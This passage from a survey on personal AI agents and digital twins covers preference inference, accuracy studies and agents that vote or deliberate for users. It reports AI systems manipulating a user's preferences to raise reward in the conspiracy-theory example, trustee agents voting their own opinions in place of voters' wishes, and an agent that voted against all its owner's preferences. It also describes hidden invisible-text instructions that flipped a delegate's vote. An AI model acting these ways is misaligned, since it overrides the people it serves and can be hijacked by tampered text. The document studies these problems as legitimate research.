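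Finally, she can take an explicit model with her to a new agent. Talebirad and colleagues call for documented formats and portable copies, so that people can change software without losing their history. The new agent can read a text file about her, even if it interprets some of it differently. Changes to one model's weights are generally useless to a different model.

All of these advantages depend on whether the readable profile drives the agent's behaviour. The agent may also be using old emails or habits from its training, and the profile may be little more than a description that happens to fit. *Why Bother Me Again?* showed experimentally that agents often fail to follow a preference even when they have been told it. Richens and colleagues note that their result proves that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

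A user or developer can test this by changing only the profile. If someone replaces "wants to see more of her family" with "needs a break from her family", and the agent still drafts the same acceptance to her brother, the original entry probably didn't produce the draft. Researchers do something similar with neural networks when they alter an internal representation and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

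Designers could also make the profile the agent's only source of information about the user. If F is the profile and X is the message it has to answer, the information limit becomes

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; F, X)

Anything she deletes from the profile then can't affect the reply, unless the message or another entry reveals it. This works only if the agent can't search her old email and nobody has trained its weights on her data. Relying on the profile alone also makes gaps in it more serious. If the profile doesn't mention her quarrel with her brother, the agent will answer him as though it had never happened, even if her inbox is full of messages about it.

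## Can a person's goals be recovered from what they say and do?

If an agent knows its user only through a profile, that profile has to contain the right goals. The user in the dinner example has turned down seven of her last ten evening invitations, and there are at least three possible explanations. She may like solitude, she may be sociable but overworked, or she may be sociable but refuse by reflex and regret it later.

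| | Busy weeks | Free weeks | What she would want from her agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes solitude | Mostly refuses | Mostly refuses | Polite refusals |
| Sociable but overworked | Mostly refuses | Mostly accepts | More free evenings |
| Sociable but refuses by reflex | Mostly refuses | Mostly refuses | A nudge to accept |

An agent can pick out the overworked woman by watching whether she accepts more invitations when her work lets up. Suppose she accepts 80% of invitations in a free week, and the woman who likes solitude accepts 20%. If the agent starts with even odds, a single acceptance in a free week makes overwork four times as likely as a taste for solitude. But watching doesn't separate the woman who likes solitude from the one who refuses by reflex, because they behave the same way in every kind of week and differ only in whether the refusals are what they want or a mistake.

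### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They split a person into two parts: a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and lapses. Her policy π is then

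π = p(R)

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Three of the possible explanations are especially crude:

- she wants exactly what she does, and always chooses perfectly;
- she wants the opposite of what she does, and always chooses as badly as possible;
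- she wants nothing in particular, and just behaves this way.

All three predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation. Yet an agent that believed the first would decline her brother's invitation, while one that believed the second would accept it. More data about her behaviour can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows how she would act in every situation.

The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of what she does. "She wants exactly what she does" needs only that description and a line or two of code, so it is almost as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account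 of her wants and biases probably needs much more code, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account from one that reverses every want and every choice rule, because the two programs are about equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments for their claim that a realistic account is more complex, but the claim is a conjecture, and their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. Still, someone has to supply what they call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, because observation alone can't provide them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree.

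A language model has probably learned many of these shared assumptions from human writing, so it is unlikely to conclude that its user hates everything she does. But the assumptions don't help it choose between solitude and reflex, because both are ordinary explanations. The agent also can't treat the user's own view of her mistakes as final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

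### Small errors in the model of the person

In practice, researchers get around the theorem by assuming a planner. The most common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. If the user refuses seven invitations in ten, the formula puts the value of refusing above the value of accepting by ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85 when β is 1. The result is the same for the woman who refuses by reflex, because the formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

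Inverse reinforcement learning works well when it correctly assumes how a person chooses actions to reach their goals, but it runs into problems when people depart from that assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that an observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality will learn a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

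Suppose that going out tonight would take 4 units of effort and later bring the user closeness to her family worth 6 units, but she counts later benefits at half their value. She values going out at 3 − 4 = −1, so she stays in. An agent that assumes she weighs present and future equally will conclude that the closeness is worth less than 4 to her. It will then turn down a family lunch that takes 5 units of effort and brings the same closeness, although at full value the lunch would leave her better off by 1.

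*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this sort of error in simulations. In one simulation, a short-sighted walker took a nearby reward because it couldn't see the one further away. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better. Across the tests, using the wrong model of people's irrationality damaged the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew about the irrationality, it sometimes improved the inferences.

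No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only slightly wrong goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case the inferred goals can be badly wrong even when the assumed model is arbitrarily close to how the person really chooses. Their proof constructs a person who departs from the model on exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which they think is unlikely in practice.

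The encouraging result needs an extra condition. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn her towards vanilla. Then

average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the goals. Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings of ten people playing a moon-landing game, in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the assumed player became more like the real ones, the inferred goal became more accurate. But the goal in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

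Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of numbers, which can mislead. Doubling every value changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same, while two sets of very small numbers can be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. They add that the encouraging result assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often the extra condition holds. When they instead measure error by how reward functions rank policies, they conclude that very mild errors about the person can produce very large errors about her goals. Their longer analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), gives exact limits on how far a person's behaviour may depart from each standard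 model before the inferences fail.

These results matter less for a digital twin because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the inferred preferences don't need to be the real ones if the aim is only to imitate behaviour.

### What a question can settle

The easiest way for an agent to resolve these ambiguities is to ask. It can identify the overworked woman by asking "Would you have gone if you'd had the evening free?" instead of waiting to see what she does in a free week. Asking "Were you glad afterwards that you stayed in?" helps it distinguish the two cases that observation can't tell apart.

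Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. The agent has to assume that she answers honestly and knows herself reasonably well. This normative assumption is much more modest than a complete theory of her biases, and she can see the agent making it. It will sometimes be wrong. For example, the woman who refuses by reflex may tell her agent that she was glad to stay in, because she has told herself the same thing.

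*The AI is the model*, a forum essay on how machines could learn values, argues that a person's values don't exist as a separate object that an agent could extract. A wish to go to the gym makes sense only within a description of a person that includes gyms, plans and going places, and an AI can't cleanly separate the wish from the rest of that description. If this is right, a line such as "wants to see more of her family" is always a summary that the reader has to fill in. Such a summary can still be useful, but two agents could read it and disagree about whether a phone call counts.

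### When words and actions disagree

Economists often treat choices as the best evidence of what people want, an approach called *revealed preference*. On this view, seven refusals outweigh one remark about family. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but object that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail. What people say can mislead too, since it takes little effort to say they want to see more of their family.

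An agent that gives behaviour more weight than statements can also create the evidence it relies on. Suppose it learns from her record that she accepts three invitations in ten, so it declines the next ten for her. If it adds those refusals to the record, she now appears to accept three in twenty, although she made none of the new decisions. The agent becomes more confident, and her brother may stop inviting her. Talebirad and colleagues warned that treating predicted behaviour as a goal can reinforce habits the user wants to drop, and this is one way it could happen. Leaving the agent's own actions out of the record would remove the false evidence, but it wouldn't bring back the invitations.

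Alternatively, both sides of the conflict may be real and belong to different selves within one person. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a dieter who buys ice cream and the same dieter who eats it at midnight as players in a game with different preferences. Schrage thinks an agent always sides with one of the players. In his example, a chief financial officer clears seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight, approving almost all of them. The tired self wants an empty queue, and by making approval easy, the agent helps that self against the one who set the quarter's priorities.

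Schrage would have users write a charter for the agent when they are calm, have time to reflect, and face no immediate temptation. The charter's authority comes from those conditions, so Schrage doesn't have to decide which of the user's selves is the real one. Suppose the financial officer's charter requires the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, and at 11 p.m. he tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and asks him to decide, rather than obeying or refusing. Over time, the log would show how often he departs from his plans and whether those departures turn out well.

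This proposal is conceptual, has no data behind it, and leaves a practical gap. At 11 p.m. the renewal either goes through or waits, so an agent that "neither obeys nor refuses" is delaying it, and the tired user still has to settle the conflict. The user can also be wrong when calm. He may have written the 5% rule before he knew that the supplier was about to cut him off. A short delay seems right when waiting does little harm, as with a reply to his brother that could go out the next morning.

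### The anchoring problem

A charter also goes out of date. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that help a user become more like the person she wants to be. Such an adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of her *aspirational self*, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. But people's ideals are often vague, romanticised or contradictory, and they change. Lang calls the resulting dilemma the *anchoring problem*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values she started with, though it may then miss a real change of heart. It can also "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she states now, which may help her excuse every lapse.

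Suppose the agent reminds its user that she wanted more time with her family, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang gives three possible explanations. The agent may have misunderstood her from the beginning, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value but deny it because it is hard to live up to. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding, and "I don't want that any more" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

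Lang narrows the problem with a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. If a concert and her brother's dinner fall on the same evening, the user can value both, and her only difficulty is that she can't attend both, which a scheduling agent can help with. In other cases the two points of view exclude each other. When she thinks as a devoted sister, being tired hardly counts as a reason to stay at home, and when she thinks as a tired person, the dinner is just another duty. Weighing reasons doesn't settle this kind of conflict, because the reasons that matter from one point of view carry little weight from the other. Lang would have the agent support, by default, the view she has endorsed on reflection, while allowing that the other may be the beginning of a better one. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong.

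Lang's remedy is *co-reasoning*, in which the agent and the user work out together what has changed. The agent contributes patterns from her past, and she contributes what she has lived through and how it felt. Each has to give reasons. The more abrupt, important and unexplained a change is, the more explanation the agent asks for before it revises its picture of her. It might ask:

- Did you use to want this?
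- What were you thinking when I suggested accepting?
- Have you found something like this too demanding before, and managed it anyway?

Feeling that she has let herself down suggests a lapse, while feeling distant from the old value suggests a real change. Neither feeling is conclusive, as Huck's guilt shows. If the conversation doesn't settle which it is, the agent leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

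Co-reasoning suits large, lasting questions better than Friday's dinner, since few people want to justify a change of mind to software before it will answer an invitation. It is also demanding, because Lang says the agent must be competent in every area of philosophy. And it is uncomfortable for an agent to refuse to correct its notes on a woman until she has persuaded it. A milder version would let her change the entry at once and keep the old one with its date, so the agent can raise the discrepancy later. Lang also recognises the risk that people give machines too much credit. If an agent tells her that she is really a family person, she may come to believe it and live accordingly, whether or not it was true.

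### When the agent changes what she wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this kind of influence mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

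In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind θ, and the AI's action can change θ:

reward at time t = R_θ(situation, action), where the next θ depends on the action

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it +100 each time. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a total of −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

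Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him believing them, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A personal agent that learned its user's preferences during her busiest year could likewise keep her evenings free long after she had begun to want company.

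They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement the system should maximise:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's, at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's, at the end | The system can ignore everything she wanted earlier |
| The person's, at the start | Lock-in, or misery once she has changed |
| The person she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
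| The person's, at each moment, with all influence ruled out | Often there is nothing left for it to do |
| The person's, now, with no planning ahead | Short-term tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

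The examples are toy problems, and they assume that the system knows exactly how the person's preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since better knowledge wouldn't remove the conflict. They also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks welcome. Suppose Bob's numbers describe a shy woman whose agent keeps urging her to attend family dinners, which she dreads at first and then comes to love. Many people would approve of that agent even though the numbers are the same, so the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

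### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of treating preferences as the target. Everyone the role affects should, on this view, have a say in those norms. The paper argues that preferences represent human values poorly. Preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or loyal, and people may be unable to rank some of the things they value on one scale. The paper also argues that theories of rational choice don't establish which preferences are acceptable.

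For a personal agent, the norms might resemble those for a good secretary, who keeps confidences and points out when a new instruction contradicts an old one. An agent could follow these norms, like the human norms Shah suggests, without working out why its user refuses invitations. The brother would also have some standing, because the agent's role affects the people who write to it.

But part of a good secretary's job is to serve her employer's aims. So norms, like a list of permissions, can limit what an agent does with an uncertain model of its user, but they can't fully replace that model.

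### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice between a *delegate*, who votes as the people she represents would vote, and a *trustee*, who votes for what she judges to be good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles. GPT-4o created profiles of 100 varied American voters, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) voted on each voter's behalf. Ten proposals were on contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five were on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Each proposal also had a reworded version on which "yes" meant the opposite.

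As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter over different periods, and a formula combined the estimates. In the simpler of two versions,

score = (1 − w) × short-term benefit + w × long-term benefit

where w is the weight on the long term, and the vote goes to the option with the higher score. The same formula could decide about dinner. If staying in is worth 60 to the user in the short term and 40 in the long term, and going is worth 40 and 70, the trustee keeps her at home when w is below 0.4 and sends her out when it is above.

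The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without reference to any voter. On the contested proposals, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards that position. The table shows the share of votes that matched it.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
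| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On most issues with an expert consensus, the votes moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, and its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

The shift was very uneven. On contested proposals, the share of votes that matched the model's own position rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also moved much more than those over $100,000. A trustee therefore changes votes most among people who disagree with the model to begin with.

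The apparent benefit is harder to interpret than the bias, because the models' own positions already matched the experts' on all five consensus issues. The trustees may have reasoned their way to the expert view, or they may have moved towards the models' own opinions, as they did on immigration. Distinguishing the two explanations would require issues on which a model initially disagrees with the experts. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served anyone's real interests. The models are now old, but newer ones may still have the problem, since the two larger models tested showed bigger gaps between the roles.

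An agent acts as a trustee when it accepts a Friday dinner with her brother that its user would have refused, because it predicts she will be glad in the long run. Experts have no consensus on whether she should go, so the agent's estimate of her long-term interest could easily be the model's own opinion about families, presented as hers. Fulay and colleagues want systems to tell users when the system is acting partly as a trustee. A personal agent could do this by showing the user the answer she would probably give and, separately, its reason for thinking she might prefer another.

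## How accurately AI systems predict and represent particular people

Real people can say whether a model has got them right, unlike the invented voters in the delegate and trustee experiment. But the results of such tests mean little without knowing how well other people do the same task. Medicine offers a comparison, because relatives often have to say what a patient would choose.

### How well relatives predict

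When a patient can't make decisions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates know what patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers.

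*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is of little use if their predictions are no more accurate.

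Even 68% may flatter the relatives. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have beaten the families. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

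Nearly everyone said yes, so chance alone would give 95.1% agreement, and κ was only 0.18. For another decision, whether to join a clinical trial, κ was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

Bioethicists have therefore proposed *patient preference predictors*, which estimate a patient's choice from what similar patients want. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they wanted surrogates to decide how to use the predictions. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. An ordinary predictor gives the same answer for everyone with the same characteristics, so only a personalised one could identify a patient who wants a treatment that most similar patients would refuse.

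### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. A language model then received one person's transcript at a time and answered survey questions as that person. The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

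The twins matched 69% of participants' survey answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because a twin can't be expected to match answers that the person changes within two weeks. The result was 0.85, which is the basis for the claim that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

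It is reasonable to scale a model's accuracy by dividing it by how consistently the person repeats her own answers, but a score of 1 doesn't mean perfect knowledge of her. Suppose she answers "yes" to a question four times in five, at random. Her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which gives it a scaled score of 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18.

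The starting point of the scale also matters. In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a new version of the study, run on Claude Opus 5.5, which allows a stricter comparison. The last column places each method on a scale that starts at the accuracy of always picking the most common answer and ends at the person's own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
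|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always choosing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, already scores 0.75 after dividing by 79.5%, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. The gain from interviews is still real, and the twins with both kinds of information captured something specific to the people they represented. They agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about that person 64% of the time. Twins with only demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the simulation 75% of the time.

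Much of the benefit remained when a random 80% of the interview transcript was removed, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries instead of the transcript, which suggests that the facts mattered more than the person's way of talking.

Interviews and survey answers did not help predict participants' choices in five economic games, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI twins given both were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake.

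### Accuracy about people and accuracy about a person

A digital twin can score well by reflecting what people in general are like. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* warns that a low average error does not show that a model can predict individuals. It found that models tended to fall back on what is typical, and that GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only within limits.

The largest test of how accurately AI systems predict particular people uses *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025). They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and much else, which took each person almost two and a half hours. When people repeated some of the tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones at a rate of about 82%. Early AI simulations of these people, called twins, reached 72% on the same tasks.

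Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then brought many of the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. *Correlation* measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who also give higher answers than other twins.

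| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question, with nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, but its improvement over a model given only demographics was not significant. It improved correlation more, though a correlation of 0.20 is weak and explains only about 4% of the variation between people.

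Peng and colleagues explain how more data can help digital twins rank people correctly without making their predictions more accurate. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographics, their digital twins both predict 3, so each is off by one point. Given full records, the twins predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but leaves each prediction off by one point. The correct order would be useful to a company choosing whom to send an advertisement, but less useful to someone whose agent has to answer yes or no for her.

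The twins also differed less from one another than the real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to get everything right when the people they represented didn't.

The gap between the two projects is probably due more to the questions than to the models. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation, 0.23, still came from GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one survey item in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The questions in the new studies were often about things that the earlier answers barely covered.

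### What people did before

A personal agent usually has a log of its user's earlier decisions of the same kind, which these twins lacked. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how much such a log helps. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the choices of separate agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants' bonus payments could depend on what the agents chose.

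An agent with no information about the person it acted for matched 65% of that person's choices. It matched 71% when given the person's written instructions and 74% when given the person's 13 earlier choices. Two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. The instructions seem to have been less effective because of how people describe themselves, since the agent matched 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices.

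People also couldn't tell which agent knew them better. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% handed their decisions to that agent, which isn't significantly better than chance. So a user's feeling that her agent understands her may be poor evidence that it does.

Studies of other logs found similar results. *DRACULA* (2026) studied which actions people wanted from AI research assistants. Predictions were much better when they used a person's own past selections instead of selections pooled from all users. Adding the person's stated aims and expertise didn't help much more, and rules that users wrote for themselves predicted less well than rules GPT wrote. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, 2026) found that a person's long-term habits and recent visits largely predict the next site, and that features from a language model added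 very little.

People's stated intentions are a weaker guide to their behavior. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), 42 Chinese students talked with AI agents while playing short games with them, and eight language models predicted the students' decisions. The models overestimated how often students did what they had said they would do. The games had low stakes, and the sample was small.

All of these studies measure predicted choices rather than endorsed goals.

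### Agents that vote

Voting is a convenient test of representation because each vote is a definite action that the person can check. Language models can learn something about individual voters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models trained on people's choices between policy proposals from the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than the simple rule that people favour whatever is in the programme of their side's candidate.

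*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Andrew Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a trial of personal agents that Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, ran with a class of 30 undergraduates. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why they were being asked to. A week later, each student talked to an agent about how she would vote. The system saved her answers in a file, which Claude Haiku 4.5 read before voting on the same ten proposals.

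On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, against 50% for coin flips. Two agents matched all ten. One of the two students had asked her agent for the questions it predicted would be hardest for her, and the other had told his to argue with him. Hall and his colleagues put the odds of two perfect scores by coin flipping at about 1 in 4,600. But if every agent had been right 62% of the time, two or more perfect scores would occur in about one class in forty. That makes it likely that some agents were better than others, but it is weak evidence for any particular interviewing method.

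The class also didn't test an agent that knew nothing about its owner. If most students voted the same way on several proposals, such an agent could have scored above 50%, and perhaps above 62%.

In the next session, the agents acted as a small legislature. They voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most, and could buy and sell votes with tokens while their owners watched but couldn't intervene. One agent voted against all of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. Ordinary error would be expected to produce one or two agents like the first in a class of 30, because an agent that is wrong 38% of the time will get all three votes wrong about 5% of the time.

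As the switched vote suggests, yes-or-no accuracy leaves out how strongly people feel and what they would trade away. Almost none of the agents had this information about their owners. An agent may correctly predict that its user would like both a quiet evening and dinner with her brother, but it can't negotiate for her without information about which one she would give up.

### Matching an adviser

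Hall's earlier essay, *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, reports a much higher figure. He wrote a prompt setting out the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, and gave the resulting agent 35 real shareholder proposals. The agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of them.

This result doesn't show that an agent can represent a person, because ISS publishes guidelines and tries to apply them consistently, and few people do either. Small changes in the prompt's wording also noticeably changed how often the model agreed with ISS, so if Hall chose the wording by its results on those 35 proposals, that prompt would probably do worse on new ones. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) also gave a model the ISS guidelines, and it matched the firm's recommendations on 75% of proposals. Neither figure shows how often a model would agree with ISS without the guidelines.

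Hall built a delegate for himself from a written account of his views on how companies should be run. He tried it on only one proposal, and it voted as he would have. He then hid a message in the proposal, in invisible characters, claiming that large investors supported it, and the delegate changed its vote. So an agent that represents its owner correctly can stop doing so when someone tampers with the text it reads. None of the twin studies tests for this kind of tampering.

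Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose such agents for people who own shares through funds. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. In the proposal, an agent would estimate the probability πᵢ that investor i supports a measure, and the fund would add these up:

support = Σ vᵢπᵢ

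where vᵢ is the investor's share of the money. Suppose 100 investors with equal shares each have a 60% chance of being in favour. The sum is 60%, but if the fund first turns each probability into a yes or no, it is 100%.

The paper presents a design and a research plan but no experiment. It recommends collecting investors' real votes and checking the predictions against them. A fund could do well on that test even if its agents were quite inaccurate, as long as their mistakes cancelled out. Digital twins' mistakes often don't cancel out, because the twins lean towards the same typical answers. A personal agent has only one user, so its mistakes can't be offset by mistakes about other people.

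### Agents that deliberate

Habermolt is a public website where agents take part in discussions for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file.
2. At intervals the user sets, it looks through open discussions and joins those for which it judges that it knows her well enough.
3. It writes an opinion for her and ranks joint statements that agents have proposed.
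4. A voting method picks the statement with the broadest support.
5. The user can edit anything the agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words, though almost all of them had substantial notes on their users. The researchers did not ask users whether the opinions were right, or run agents with empty files for comparison.

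That is what one would expect if the agents were mostly writing the model's own view of the subject. It isn't proof, since people may really agree, and only 33 opinions came from interviews, with users who cared enough to do one. Agents with longer notes about their users wrote slightly less distinctive opinions.

In one test, two language models compared each joint statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions, and judged which fitted each agent better. The site's method won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. But the judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, they would have chosen a statement that suited the misunderstanding.

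Users could correct such errors, but of 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys conclude that an agent has to recognise when it has a real basis for speaking and when it is guessing.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

The earlier comparison of acting with asking also gives the accuracy an agent needs. Let G be how much better the right action is for the user than the wrong one, c the penalty for interrupting her, and p the chance that the agent's choice is right. The agent should act without asking only if (1 − p) × G is less than c, which means

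p > 1 − c/G

In the dinner example, where G is 20 and c is 7, this gives the same 65% as before. Keeping c at 7, these illustrative stakes show how quickly the requirement rises:

| Decision | G | Accuracy needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 10 | None beyond a best guess |
| Answer the brother's invitation | 20 | 65% |
| Cancel a meeting with a client | 70 | 90% |
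| Buy a nonrefundable flight | 700 | 99% |

The flight is Ellis and Huang's own example of an expensive mistake, a cheap ticket with an extremely long layover.

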